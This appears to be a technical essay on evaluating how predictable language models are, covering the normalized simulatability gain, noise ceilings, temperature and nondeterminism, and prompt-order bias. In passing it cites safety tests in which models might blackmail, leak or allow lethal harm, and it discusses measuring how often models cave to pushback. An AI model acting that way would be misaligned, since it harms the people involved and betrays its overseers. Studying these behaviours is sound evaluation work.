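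### The gain from an explanation

When the test is about an explanation, the natural baseline is the same predictor without it. To get the Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG), Mayne and colleagues divide the gain in agreement by the largest gain that was possible:

$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}.$$

The formula has the same form as kappa, but uses a measured baseline instead of an estimate of chance agreement. A predictor whose accuracy rises from 72% to 82% has removed 10 of its 28 errors per hundred predictions, so its NSG is about 36%. An NSG of 0 means the explanation didn't help, and a negative value means it caused more errors than it removed.

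The study used 18 reference models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The test contained 7,000 pairs of an original and a counterfactual question, 1,000 from each of the seven datasets on health, business, income and moral dilemmas. The results are averages over the five predictors, four of which were also reference models. The table shows the lowest and highest results, along with results for some of the larger models.

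| Reference model | Agreement without explanation | Agreement with explanation | Gain (points) | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 3.8 | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 10.3 | 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 10.8 | 36.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 10.1 | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 9.6 | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 7.4 | 28.4% |
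| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 7.8 | 30.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 8.1 | 28.4% |

All 18 models had a positive gain, between 3.8 and 10.8 points, and the NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. Randomness in the reference answers keeps the best possible NSG below 100%, so these figures somewhat understate how much the explanations help. In the Qwen 3 family, the NSG rose with every increase in model size. The commercial models showed no such trend, and Gemma 3 4B, a small model, had the highest NSG.

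The NSG varied widely between subjects. Across all reference models, it was 42.8% on diabetes questions and 6.0% on moral dilemmas. For Gemma 3 12B on the dilemmas it was −30.4%, so predictors made almost a third more errors after reading its explanations. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car run into four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue, and explained that with equal numbers it would avoid taking active measures. When the car was heading for the women instead, it steered into the men, although anyone who believed its explanation would have expected it to let the car continue.

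Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. Across the ten models they list, this happened in between 5.8% of cases (Gemini 3 Flash) and 15.1% (Qwen 3 0.6B). These figures probably overstate how often explanations mislead predictors, because they include questions that the predictors would have got wrong anyway.

Results also depend on what the baseline predictor is shown. In an additional test with the Qwen 3 models, Mayne and colleagues gave the baseline predictor only the new question, hiding the original question and the model's answer to it. Qwen 3 0.6B then had the largest gain in its family, although it had the smallest in the main test. It nearly always gives the same answer, so seeing one of its answers helps a lot in predicting the next, and the explanation adds little more. A ranking of explanations therefore means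 little unless the evaluator reports what the baseline predictor was shown.

### Predictors that expect too much change

Without explanations, Qwen3-32B, one of the five predictors, agreed with the reference models only 65.0% of the time. Many of its errors came from expecting the answer to change whenever the question did. When the reference model had kept its answer, Qwen3-32B predicted a different one 38.8% of the time. All five predictors had this tendency. The table shows how it relates to their gains; the NSG column is calculated from the two agreement columns.

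| Predictor | Agreement without → with explanation | Gain (points) | NSG | False changes without → with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% → 76.9% | 11.9 | 34% | 38.8% → 20.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% → 77.8% | 10.9 | 33% | 35.4% → 18.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% → 79.5% | 11.3 | 36% | 29.9% → 14.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% → 83.2% | 5.2 | 24% | 21.0% → 13.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% → 84.2% | 4.8 | 23% | 17.2% → 11.8% |

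Explanations roughly halved the false changes for the three weaker predictors. Mayne and colleagues rightly take this as a sign that explanations correct a real bias, but it doesn't show how much the predictors learned about the particular model. Suppose the reference models kept their answer in 70% of the pairs. The drop in false changes would then add 12.9 points to Qwen3-32B's agreement (0.7 × 18.4), more than its total gain of 11.9, so the explanations would have made it slightly worse at predicting the changes that did happen. Under the same assumption, repeating the original answer every time would score 70%, more than Qwen3-32B scores without explanations.

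The 70% is an illustration, but an evaluator can count the real share from the recorded answers. A useful extra baseline would be a predictor that gets no explanation but is told how often the model changes its answer. If this baseline achieves most of the gain seen with explanations, the explanations helped mainly by showing that small differences rarely change the model's answer.

Hong and Roth found the opposite bias in their study of general-knowledge questions, where the predictors, two language models of different strength, tended to repeat the original answer too often. Explanations from GPT-4 reduced this bias, most of all where GPT-4's original answer was wrong. In those cases, the predictors repeated the wrong answer 20 to 30 percentage points less often on follow-up questions written by language models. Whether a predictor expects too much change or too little evidently depends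 on the predictor and the questions, and an explanation can raise agreement by correcting either bias.

### Stronger predictors gain less

The two strongest predictors in the table, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, gained only about 5 points, while the others gained 11 or 12. This is partly because a predictor that is already right 79% of the time has less room to improve. NSG is meant to correct for that by measuring the gain as a share of the remaining errors, but the two strongest predictors' NSG was also lower, at 23% or 24% compared with 33% to 36% for the others. The two groups may not have faced exactly the same questions, because the two strongest each made about 20,000 predictions in this analysis and the others each made about 122,000.

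The five predictors ranked the 18 reference models in broadly similar order, so their differences matter less for comparing those models. But a claim such as "explanations remove a third of the errors" depends heavily on the predictor, since it is true of only some of them.

Hong and Roth report the same pattern. Explanations raised the weaker predictor's agreement by about 30 points and the stronger one's by about 15. The 30-point gain may overstate how much the explanations helped. On questions with added background facts, the weaker predictor scored only 40.5% without explanations, which is low for a choice between "yes" and "no". Hong and Roth also report how often each predictor made a guess, so the low score probably reflects questions it declined to answer. A predictor that declines 40% of the questions would gain 20 points by answering them at random. An explanation with no useful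 information could therefore raise agreement just by making the predictor guess more often.

Their human participants gained much less. Agreement rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 15 more correct predictions in 700, for an NSG of 5%. Participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. One participant read that mail carriers have a safer job than some others and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as a case where a plausible detail led someone to abandon a correct first guess. People who become much more confident but hardly more accurate may be worse off, because they have less reason to check.

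Explanations can even make strong predictors less accurate. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied odd behaviour in realistic conversations. In one, Gemma 3 27B misread a short code snippet in 26 out of 30 replies. After an investigating model renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 replies. Predictors saw the original conversation and a proposed edit, and predicted whether the edit would change the behaviour.

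Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models to explain their own behaviour, using the findings of thousands of such investigations. They then tested the explanations on five predictors, from Gemma 3 12B up to Claude Opus 4.8. The explanations didn't help any of the predictors before training, but afterwards they helped the weakest and made the strongest worse. Karvonen and colleagues believe that the trained models made confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

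The same explanations can help a weaker predictor and hurt a stronger one. Suppose they point to the right prediction 70% of the time, and every predictor follows them. A predictor that scored 60% on its own rises to 70%, for an NSG of 25%. A predictor that scored 85% falls to 70%, so it makes twice as many errors and its NSG is −100%. Real predictors don't follow explanations blindly, but to avoid such losses they would have to know which ones to ignore.

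The study also tested three interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity. They didn't improve Opus 4.8's predictions overall, or those of predictors from OpenAI and Google. In one case, Gemma had copied the word "xqc" from the default setting of an unrelated tool. One interpretability tool reported thoughts about famous streamers, and xqc is one. Because of this report, Opus 4.8 put the probability that changing the default would remove the behaviour at 0.32, down from 0.56. Changing the default did remove it. Opus 4.8 had predicted this correctly without the report, based on the word appearing nowhere else in the conversation.

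These negative results don't contradict those of Mayne and colleagues. When a patient is described by a dozen features, a model's explanation has only those features to choose from, and one that mentions the right feature is easy to apply to the next patient. But in a long conversation, almost anything could have caused the model's behaviour.

### What NSG misses when the predictor knows the task

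A predictor that knows medicine will assume that a model counts age as a risk factor for heart disease. If the model truthfully explains that it relied on the patient's age, the predictor's guesses may not change, and the NSG would then be 0. A predictor with no medical knowledge could gain a lot from the same explanation. NSG measures what an explanation adds for a particular predictor, so a low value doesn't mean that the explanation is false or leaves out the real reasons.

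High values can also mislead, because an explanation can make the predictor better at the task. If the reference model is right 80% of the time, and a predictor that uses its own answers as predictions is right 70% of the time, they agree on 62% of the questions. If the predictor then learns some medicine from the explanations and gets 90% right, agreement rises to 74%, which gives an NSG of 32%. That is within the range Mayne and colleagues report for real models, although this predictor has learned nothing about how the reference model differs from any other competent answerer.

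The table compares this with explanations that reveal some of the model's peculiar mistakes. The figures are invented, and chosen to give both kinds the same overall effect.

| Agreement | No explanation | Explanation teaches the task | Explanation reveals the model's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the model is right (80% of questions) | 70% | 90% | 75% |
| Where the model is wrong (20% of questions) | 30% | 10% | 70% |
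| All questions | 62% | 74% | 74% |
| Balanced test, half errors | 50% | 50% | 72.5% |
| NSG on all questions | – | 32% | 32% |
| NSG on the balanced test | – | 0% | 45% |

The overall NSG can't distinguish an explanation that teaches the task from one that reveals how the model behaves. On the balanced test, an explanation that teaches the task produces no net gain, because it improves predictions where the model is right and worsens them equally where the model is wrong. Mayne and colleagues balanced their questions by the correct label, which doesn't cancel the gain in this way, so some of their gain could come from better knowledge of medicine or incomes. That is unlikely to explain the whole gain, since explanations from other models that had given the same answer helped somewhat less.

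*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* gives more direct evidence that explanations carry information about the task. Models answered questions about a short passage, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passage. Reading Llama 3 8B's written reasoning raised the share of exact matches with Llama's answers by 24.0 points. The same reasoning raised the share of matches with other models' answers by 18.2 points on average. Those models hadn't written the reasoning, so it presumably helped by pointing to what the passage did and didn't contain. The difference of about 6 points is more likely to reflect knowledge of Llama in particular, though some models may be easier to predict than others.

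Mayne and colleagues point out that NSG becomes less stable as the baseline rises, and that better predictors and better reference models both raise the baseline. If a predictor already agrees with the model on 97% of 1,000 questions, only 30 errors remain. Six additional correct predictions then give an NSG of 20%, though they could easily be luck. When the baseline is this high, the evaluator needs more questions or harder ones.

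An evaluator can't split the moral dilemma results by whether the model answered correctly, because the dilemmas have no right answers. The evaluator could instead split them by whether the reference model gives the same answer as most other capable models, and check separately whether an explanation helps on the dilemmas where it doesn't. A predictor that relies only on how models usually answer will get those dilemmas wrong.

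## Randomness in the answers and the best possible score

Even a predictor that has the exact probability of each answer will make errors if the reference model answers partly at random. Suppose the model says "yes" about the older heart patient in 70% of runs, but the evaluator records a run in which it says "no". The predictor answers "yes" and is marked wrong. The *noise ceiling* is the best score such a predictor can expect. An agreement of 81% is close to the best possible if the ceiling is 85%, but well below it if the ceiling is 99%.

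### The ceiling for one question

Let $p$ be the probability that the model answers "yes" to a yes/no question, and suppose the evaluator records one sampled answer. A predictor that says "yes" with probability $q$ then matches the record with probability

$$A(q) = pq + (1-p)(1-q) = (1-p) + (2p-1)q.$$

If $p$ is above 0.5, the chance of a match rises with $q$, so the best strategy is to say "yes" every time, which matches with probability $p$. If $p$ is below 0.5, it is best to say "no" every time, which matches with probability $1-p$. The best possible expected score is therefore $\max(p, 1-p)$.

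An exact copy of the model doesn't reach this ceiling if it samples its prediction. The copy says "yes" with probability $q = p$, so it matches with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. At $p = 0.7$ that is 58%, while an *oracle*, a hypothetical predictor that always names the likelier answer, gets 70%. For $p$ of at least 0.5, the gap between them is

$$p - \left[p^2 + (1-p)^2\right] = (1-p)(2p-1).$$

The gap is zero at 0.5 and at 1, and largest at 0.75, where the copy loses 12.5 points. This is because the copy sometimes predicts the unlikely answer, usually when the model gives the likely one. In a self-prediction test, a model that foresees its own behaviour perfectly would lose the same points if the evaluator sampled its predictions at temperature 1. Sampling them at temperature 0 avoids most of this loss.

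When there are more than two possible answers, the oracle's expected score is the probability of the most likely answer, and the copy's is the sum of the squared probabilities of all the answers. Binder and colleagues give the example of a model that names "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. Here the oracle scores 60% and the copy 46%. If the evaluator asks only for the second character, which "cat" and "bat" share, the scores rise to 70% and 58%. Two tests of the same model can therefore have different best possible scores just because they cover different properties of its answers.

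### One hundred questions

Most tests mix questions that the model answers consistently with others on which its answers vary. Suppose a test has 100 yes/no questions. The model always gives the same answer to 70 of them, gives one answer 80% of the time on each of another 20, and is evenly split between yes and no on each of the last 10.

| Questions | Probability of the likelier answer | Expected matches, oracle | Expected matches, sampling copy |
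|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 1.0 | 70 | 70 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 16 | 13.6 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 100 | | 91 | 88.6 |

No predictor can have an expected score above 91% on this test, however much it knows about the model's habits. The 91% is an average over possible records, so the oracle might score slightly higher or lower on any one of them. The number of matches has a variance of 5.7 (20 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.5 × 0.5) and a standard deviation of about 2.4. A score of 93% may therefore be due to luck, but at 97% the evaluator should check whether the predictor somehow saw the reference answers.

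The evaluator doesn't know $p$ and has to estimate it by asking each question repeatedly. Using the share of runs that gave the more frequent answer as the ceiling gives too high an estimate for questions on which the model's answers vary. If the model is evenly split between two answers and the evaluator asks five times, one answer must come up at least three times, and the more frequent one takes 69% of the runs on average. With 20 runs it still takes 59%, although the true ceiling is 50%. A safer method uses half of the runs to decide which answer is likelier and the other half to measure how often the model gives that answer. This estimate tends to be slightly too low, because the first half sometimes picks the wrong answer, so the true ceiling probably lies between the two estimates.

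Even two runs per question tell the evaluator a good deal. If $M$ is the share of yes/no questions on which the two runs match, then, apart from sampling error, the ceiling $C$ satisfies

$$M \le C \le \frac{1 + \sqrt{2M-1}}{2}.$$

The lower limit holds because the oracle never does worse than a sampling copy. The ceiling reaches the upper limit if the model's answers are equally random on every question. For the 100 questions, $M$ is 0.886, so the ceiling must be between 88.6% and 93.9%, and its actual value is 91%. If an evaluator asks 400 control questions twice and 92% of the answers match, as in the earlier example of a check for model updates, the ceiling on those questions is between 92% and about 96%. Asking twice requires only one extra answer per question, and a random subset of the questions is enough.

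### How much NSG is attainable

The formula for NSG divides the gain from an explanation by all of the predictor's errors, including those that no explanation could prevent. Suppose a predictor scores 71% on the 100 questions without an explanation. The best possible explanation would raise this to 91%, so the NSG can't exceed

$$\frac{0.91 - 0.71}{1 - 0.71} = 69\%.$$

If a real explanation raises the score to 81%, the NSG is 34%, even though the explanation produced half of the attainable gain (10 of 20 points).

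Mayne and colleagues estimated this limit for two of their reference models. They had Qwen3-32B and Gemma 3 27B answer all the counterfactual questions many times, found each model's most likely answer, and calculated how an oracle would have scored. The last two rows of the table are calculated from their figures.

| | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Measured NSG | 35.6% | 34.9% |
| Highest possible NSG | 77.8% | 91.0% |
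| Share of the possible NSG achieved | 46% | 38% |
| Ceiling on agreement | 93.6% | 97.4% |

The two models have almost the same NSG, but Qwen's explanations achieved a larger share of the possible gain, because Qwen's answers are more random and its best possible score is therefore lower. Predictors given explanations still got about 19% of the answers wrong for each model. Randomness accounts for roughly a third of those errors for Qwen and a seventh for Gemma. Mayne and colleagues are therefore right that most of the remaining errors have other causes, at least for these two models.

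The paper's appendix extends the analysis to the whole Qwen 3 family and attributes 5–15% to the models' inconsistency. This is presumably a share of all predictions, since Qwen3-32B's ceiling is 6.4 points below 100%, which is within that range, while inconsistency's share of the errors, a third, is not. At 15%, the ceiling would be about 85%, so a predictor that already scores 80% on such a model could gain at most about five points from better explanations.

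Randomness can also make a good explanation look misleading. Mayne and colleagues count 7.4% of Qwen3-32B's explanations and 6.2% of Gemma 3 27B's as highly misleading, because all five predictors were wrong after reading them. But even if every explanation led all five predictors to the model's likelier answer, they would all be wrong whenever the evaluator recorded the unlikely one, which happens in about 6.4% of cases for Qwen and 2.6% for Gemma. Some of the unlikely answers must have fallen on questions where the predictors disagreed, so randomness adds less than this to the share of explanations counted as highly misleading. An evaluator could measure how much it adds by asking the model the "misleading" questions again and counting how often it repeats the recorded answer.

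An evaluator who corrects for the ceiling should still report the uncorrected figure, because erratic answers are a problem for users whatever their cause. A model that gives a patient a different diagnosis on every third run is hard to rely on, even if its explanations score as high as the ceiling allows. Mayne and colleagues argue that a perfectly faithful explanation would mention the uncertainty, for example by stating that the case is close to even, but they never saw a model do this. Such an explanation wouldn't improve agreement, because a predictor still has to pick one answer and will be wrong half the time on an evenly split question. It could help only in a test that scores predicted probabilities.

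### Ceilings for correlations

When the reference answers are rates, such as how often a model caves to pushback in each exam subject, evaluators usually score predictions by their correlation with the recorded rates. Chance affects these rates too. If a model caves 30% of the time and the evaluator records 20 answers, the standard error is about 10 percentage points, so two subjects with the same true rate can easily appear 15 points apart.

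Statisticians describe this with *reliability*, the share of the variation between recorded rates that reflects real differences. If the true rates have variance $V_t$ and the noise adds variance $V_e$, then

$$\rho = \frac{V_t}{V_t + V_e}.$$

Measuring all the rates a second time would give a correlation of $\rho$, the reliability, with the first measurement. A perfect predictor, which outputs the true rates, would reach $\sqrt{\rho}$. With a reliability of 0.64, these correlations are 0.64 and 0.80. The second measurement scores lower because, like the sampling copy, it has noise of its own.

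Blandfort and Pawar estimate the ceiling with a *parametric bootstrap*, which simulates repeated measurements. If the recorded rate for a subject is 30% from 20 answers, the bootstrap simulates 20 new answers, each with a 30% chance of being "caves". It does this twice for every subject and correlates the two sets of simulated rates. The average correlation over 300 repetitions is the estimated reliability, and its square root is the ceiling. Blandfort and Pawar calculate a separate ceiling for each combination of model and evaluation, and express each prediction method's correlation as a share of that ceiling.

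They drop any combination with a reliability below 0.5, which means a ceiling below about 0.71, because noise then accounts for more of the variation than real differences do. This removed six combinations from the test data, five of them from DiscrimEval, which tests whether an applicant's demographics change decisions about things such as loans and parole. The models' rates varied there, but the sampling error was about as large as the variation. Another nine combinations dropped out because the model never showed the behaviour. GPT-5.5, for instance, took no harmful action in any of 24 scenarios about blackmail, leaks and lethal inaction, with 20 samples each. A predictor that expects 0% everywhere is correct in such a case, but the correlation is undefined because there is no order to predict.

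The bootstrap has two weaknesses, which bias the ceiling in opposite directions. The first is that the recorded rates already contain noise, which the simulation treats as real differences between subjects. Suppose every subject had the same true rate. The recorded rates would still differ by chance, and the simulated pairs would correlate at about 0.5, although the true reliability is 0. That is right at the cut-off, so some sets of pure noise could pass. Blandfort and Pawar mention no correction for this. The error is small when the real differences are large. For example, a true reliability of 0.80 would come out as about 0.83.

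The estimated ceiling can also be too low, because the simulation treats the model as equally likely to cave on every question in a subject. Suppose a model always caves on 6 of the 20 questions and never on the other 14. Its rate would be exactly 30% every time, yet the bootstrap would give a standard error of 10 points. A predictor given the 20 questions could in principle predict which six the model caves on, but for a predictor given only the subject's name, the choice of questions is also random. The true ceiling can therefore be higher for a predictor that sees the questions, so a single estimate doesn't suit both.

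### What each setting asks the predictor to know

The evaluator's settings determine how much randomness there is in the recorded answers. The table applies four of these settings to the 100 questions above, assuming that every answer is a single token and that the model at least slightly prefers one answer on the ten questions where it is almost evenly split.

| Reference answer | What the predictor needs to know | Oracle | Copy that answers in the same way |
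|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | Which option is ahead, however narrowly | 100% | about 100% |
| One sample at temperature 0.5 | Which option is likelier | 93.8% | 92.8% |
| One sample at temperature 1 | Which option is likelier | 91.0% | 88.6% |
| Most frequent answer in 11 runs at temperature 1 | Which option is likelier | 94.8% | 94.5% |

At temperature 0 the record contains almost no randomness, so the best possible score is close to 100%. But reaching it requires knowledge that may be of no practical use. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 50.1%, the record contains only "yes", and the predictor has to know that the probability is just above 50%. A predictor that knows only that the model is undecided will get half of these questions wrong and score 95%. The best possible score at temperature 0 also doesn't reflect how predictable the model is for users who run it at a higher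 temperature.

A single sample at temperature 1 is closer to ordinary use, but it lowers the score of every predictor that does better than guessing. If the model answers a question one way with probability 0.8, a predictor that is right at temperature 0 will be right only 80% of the time at temperature 1. Temperatures between 0 and 1 give intermediate results, and the best possible score at 0.5 is 93.8%. A report of "90% agreement" therefore needs to include the temperature, because that score is almost the best possible at temperature 1 but leaves 10 avoidable errors per 100 answers at temperature 0.

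Majority voting removes much of the randomness while keeping the temperature at 1. With 11 runs, an answer with probability 0.8 wins the vote almost 99% of the time. On questions where the model is almost evenly split, chance still decides the vote, so the best possible score approaches 95% quickly, but raising it much further would take an enormous number of runs. Using 11 runs requires 11 times as many answers. An evaluator comparing predictors is usually better off spending the money on new questions and repeating only enough of them to estimate the best possible score.

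When a model reasons in writing, its answer at temperature 0 can differ from its most frequent answer at temperature 1. Suppose the model can start its reasoning about a patient in one of three ways. It has a 40% chance of starting with the normal test results, which lead it to answer "no". It has a 30% chance of starting with his age and a 30% chance of starting with his chest pain, and both lead it to answer "yes". At temperature 0, the model follows the most probable opening and answers "no" every time. At temperature 1, it answers "yes" in 60% of runs. An oracle that predicts the temperature 0 answer would therefore be wrong about this patient if scored against the most frequent answer at temperature 1, and vice versa.

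Turning reasoning on therefore changes what the predictor has to foresee. Without reasoning, the answer depends on the probabilities the model computes right after reading the question. With reasoning, the probability of "yes" is an average over all the lines of thought $r$ that the model might write:

$$P(\text{yes}) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(\text{yes} \mid r).$$

Reasoning could raise the ceiling if most lines of thought lead to the same conclusion, or lower it if small differences at the start lead to different conclusions. The figures from Mayne and colleagues fit the second possibility, since Qwen3-32B reasons and has a lower ceiling than Gemma 3 27B, which doesn't. But the two models come from different companies and differ in many other ways. A clean test would compare one model's ceilings with reasoning on and off.

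The predictor and the reference model can use different settings. Blandfort and Pawar record behaviour by repeated sampling but ask for the predicted rates at temperature 0. They accept that this may shift the predictions up or down, but argue that it does little harm to a correlation, which depends on how the conditions compare with one another. That argument doesn't apply to their other measure, the average error in the predicted rates, because a shift directly affects it.

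### Why temperature 0 can still give different answers

At temperature 0 a model should give the same answer to the same prompt every time, but models that run on company servers often don't. This is because computers keep a limited number of digits when they add, so the order of the additions can change the result. If a machine keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 100.8, which rounds to 101.

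Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by an AI company, attributes the varying order to changes in server load, as the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reports on his blog. A server processes requests from several users together in a *batch*, and the software arranges its sums differently for batches of different sizes. The model's answer about the heart patient can therefore depend on how many other people were using the service at that moment. Other types of chip have the same problem. The post argues that a common explanation, that graphics chips run many calculations in parallel and these finish in a different order each time, is incomplete. In its test, a graphics chip multiplied the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times, and the results were identical to the last digit.

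The differences are tiny and usually have no effect. But if two tokens are almost equally probable, a change in the last digit can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that token. In the lab's experiment, which lecture slides from UNC Charlotte summarise, Qwen3-235B answered the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different texts. After the lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 texts were identical.

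Suiche reports in *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable* that the original texts were the same for the first 102 tokens. This suggests that a one-word diagnosis is fairly unlikely to change, though a near tie on that word could still flip it. A diagnosis after 1,000 tokens of reasoning has many more chances to change. An evaluator who uses temperature 0 with reasoning should ask some questions twice, at different times of day, before assuming that the best possible score is 100%.

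Making the answers identical also slows the model down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the lab's method to an open-source program for running models. The program ran 34.35% slower on average with two of the supported methods for one part of the calculation, whereas the lab had reported a 61.5% slowdown. Only someone who controls the server can switch on the lab's method, so it helps with open-weight models, but with a company's hosted model only if the company offers it.

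LMSYS's version also lets the user set a *seed*, a number that fixes the random choices, so that repeating a request at temperature 1 gives the same answer. This makes the record reproducible but doesn't raise the noise ceiling, because the model might have answered "no" with another seed, and a predictor can't work out from the seed which answer the model will give. The seed wouldn't help a model predict itself either. The prediction prompt differs from the original question, so the same random choices don't lead to the same answer.

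### Scoring a whole distribution

If a model says "yes" 70% of the time, an evaluator can ask the predictor for the 70% instead of a single answer. This removes the ceiling on agreement, since a perfect predictor makes no error even when the model's answers vary. It also requires the predictor to know more. Predictors that put the probability of "yes" at 51% and at 99% now get different scores, whereas they would get the same score if they only had to name the more likely answer.

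One measure is the *mean absolute deviation*, the average distance between predicted and actual probabilities. Binder and colleagues used a version of it to test whether models know how likely their own answers are. They asked 1,000 original questions and the matching hypothetical questions 20 times each at temperature 1. They then calculated how often each property occurred, such as "a" as the second character of the answer, and sorted the cases into bins by that frequency. If $\bar{y}_b$ is the average actual probability in bin $b$, $\bar{q}_b$ the average predicted probability, and $B$ the number of bins, the error is

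$$\mathrm{MAD} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \left|\bar{y}_b - \bar{q}_b\right|.$$

When Llama 3.1 70B predicted the second character of its own continuation of a sequence of animals, the error was 23.0 percentage points before any training. Self-prediction training reduced the error to 8.7 points, while cross-prediction training reduced it only to 21.3. After self-prediction training, the model was well calibrated for its second and third most likely answers as well as its most likely one.

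Binder and colleagues find this surprising because the training examples contained only temperature-0 answers. An example such as "your second character here would be *a*" doesn't show whether the probability of that answer was 95% or 40%. Cross-prediction training used the same kind of examples, so the examples alone can't explain the difference between 8.7 and 21.3. The comparison with the untrained model is less informative because untrained models refused about half of the hypothetical questions.

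The three numbers come from only one dataset and one property. GPT-4o showed a similar advantage across four properties, but Llama's advantage was clear only for the first word and the second character. It wasn't clear for ethical choices or for whether the answer was among a given set of options, which are closer to what a safety team would want to know.

The bins also hide some errors. Suppose the model gives "a" 70% of the time on each of two questions and predicts 50% for one and 90% for the other. The average prediction is 70%, so the bin shows no error, although both predictions are 20 points off. A low score therefore shows only that the predicted probabilities are right on average among cases of similar frequency, not for each question. An evaluator can detect such errors by also averaging the size of the error on each question. With 20 samples, that average wouldn't reach zero even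 for a perfect predictor, because at a true probability of 70%, the recorded share would be off by about 8 points on average by chance.

The other common measure is the *KL divergence*, which is also the building block of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If $p_k$ is the actual probability of answer $k$ and $q_k$ the predicted one, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

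The divergence is zero if the prediction is exactly right and very large for confident errors. If the model answers "yes" 70% of the time, a prediction of 50% gives a divergence of 0.08 with natural logarithms, and a prediction of 99% gives 0.78. The second divergence is more than nine times as large, although the predictions are off by 20 and 29 points respectively. A prediction of 100% would give an infinite divergence, because it rules out an answer that does occur. Evaluators have to decide how to treat such cases before they see the results, for instance by capping all predictions at 99%.

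Naphade and colleagues tested whether a model can predict, without reasoning, the answer it will reach by reasoning. As the reference, they averaged the probabilities that the model stated after ten reasoned runs on a moral dilemma. They then used KL divergence to compare this reference with the model's unreasoned prediction of its eventual choice and with its unreasoned answer to the dilemma, which they call its "gut" response. The gut response is a sensible baseline because a model whose reasoning usually leaves its first answer unchanged could predict itself well by repeating that answer. When they varied how much GPT-5.2 could reason, its predictions were on average much closer to the reasoned answers than its gut responses were.

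Naphade and colleagues take this as definitive evidence that the model has access to its long-term behaviour, but their choice of measure allows a simpler explanation. If gut responses tend to be very confident, any prompt that makes the model more cautious will lower the divergence, even if the model cannot predict which way its reasoning will go. In the example above, a model that answers "50%" to everything would do far better than one with a gut response of 99%. A fairer test would add a baseline that gives the same moderate probability for every dilemma, or that moves the gut responses towards 50% by a fixed amount chosen on separate questions. If the model's predictions beat that baseline too, they contain information about the particular dilemma.

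## How prompt formats change measured agreement

Even at temperature 0, rewording a question about an older heart patient can change the model's answer. Wording affects measured agreement in three ways. It can change the reference model's answer, so that a prediction that is right for one wording is wrong for another. It can change the prediction even when the reference model's answer stays the same. And when the predictor and the reference model receive the same format, a shared bias, such as favouring the first option on a list, can make their answers match even if the predictor has no information about the reference model.

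An evaluator can write two versions of the prompt format, give both to the reference model and the predictor, and score agreement for all four combinations. Comparing the reference model's two sets of answers shows how much the wording changes its behaviour, and comparing the predictor's two sets shows how much the wording changes its predictions. If agreement is higher when both models get the same version, the shared format is producing some of the matches.

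### Two answerers who prefer the first option

Suppose a reference model and a predictor answer questions with two options, and each independently picks the first option 70% of the time, whatever the options are. If both get the options in the same order, they both pick the first on 49% of the questions and both pick the second on 9%, so they agree on 58%. If the predictor gets the options in reverse order, they agree only when one picks its first option and the other picks its second, which happens on 42% of the questions (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7).

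If the two sides pick the first option with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the difference between the two arrangements is

$$A_{\text{same}} - A_{\text{reversed}} = (2p-1)(2q-1),$$

which is 16 points here. Kappa removes this effect only if the evaluator records positions. With entries such as "first" and "second", the agreement expected by chance is 58%, and kappa is 0. With entries such as "ill" and "healthy", each in first place half the time, the expected agreement is 50%, and kappa is 0.16 for two answerers who are guessing.

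Averaging over both orders solves the problem. The mean of 58% and 42% is 50%, and it would be 50% for any values of $p$ and $q$. The average also preserves real agreement. Suppose the two sides give the same firm answer to 40% of the questions and guess as before on the rest. They agree on 74.8% of questions in the same order and 65.2% in reverse order. The average is 70%, which is what they would score if neither favoured the first option.

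An evaluator who can read the model's probabilities can remove the habit from each answer before comparing anything. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, asked models which of two sentences was better, once with the good sentence as option A and once as option B. A model passed an item if

$$\log P(\text{A} \mid \text{good first}) + \log P(\text{B} \mid \text{good second}) > \log P(\text{A} \mid \text{good second}) + \log P(\text{B} \mid \text{good first}).$$

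Suppose a model answers "A" with a probability of 80% when A is the good sentence and 60% when A is the bad one. A test that used only one order would mark the model right if A were the good sentence and wrong if A were the bad one. Summing over both orders marks it right, because the model gives A a higher probability when A is good. A fixed preference for A adds the same amount to both sides of the inequality, so it cancels out.

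Sometimes a model's tendency to choose the first option is part of the behaviour the evaluator wants to predict. If a clinic's software always lists "yes" first, this tendency affects real patients. The evaluator should then keep the clinic's order for the reference model, tell the predictor what that order is, and vary only the order of the predictor's own options.

### Asking for the output or for a property of it

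The strongest case of a shared format is a self-prediction question that asks for the output itself, because the model can simply answer the original question. At temperature 0, its answer will nearly always match its own reference answer, so the score measures repeatability rather than self-prediction.

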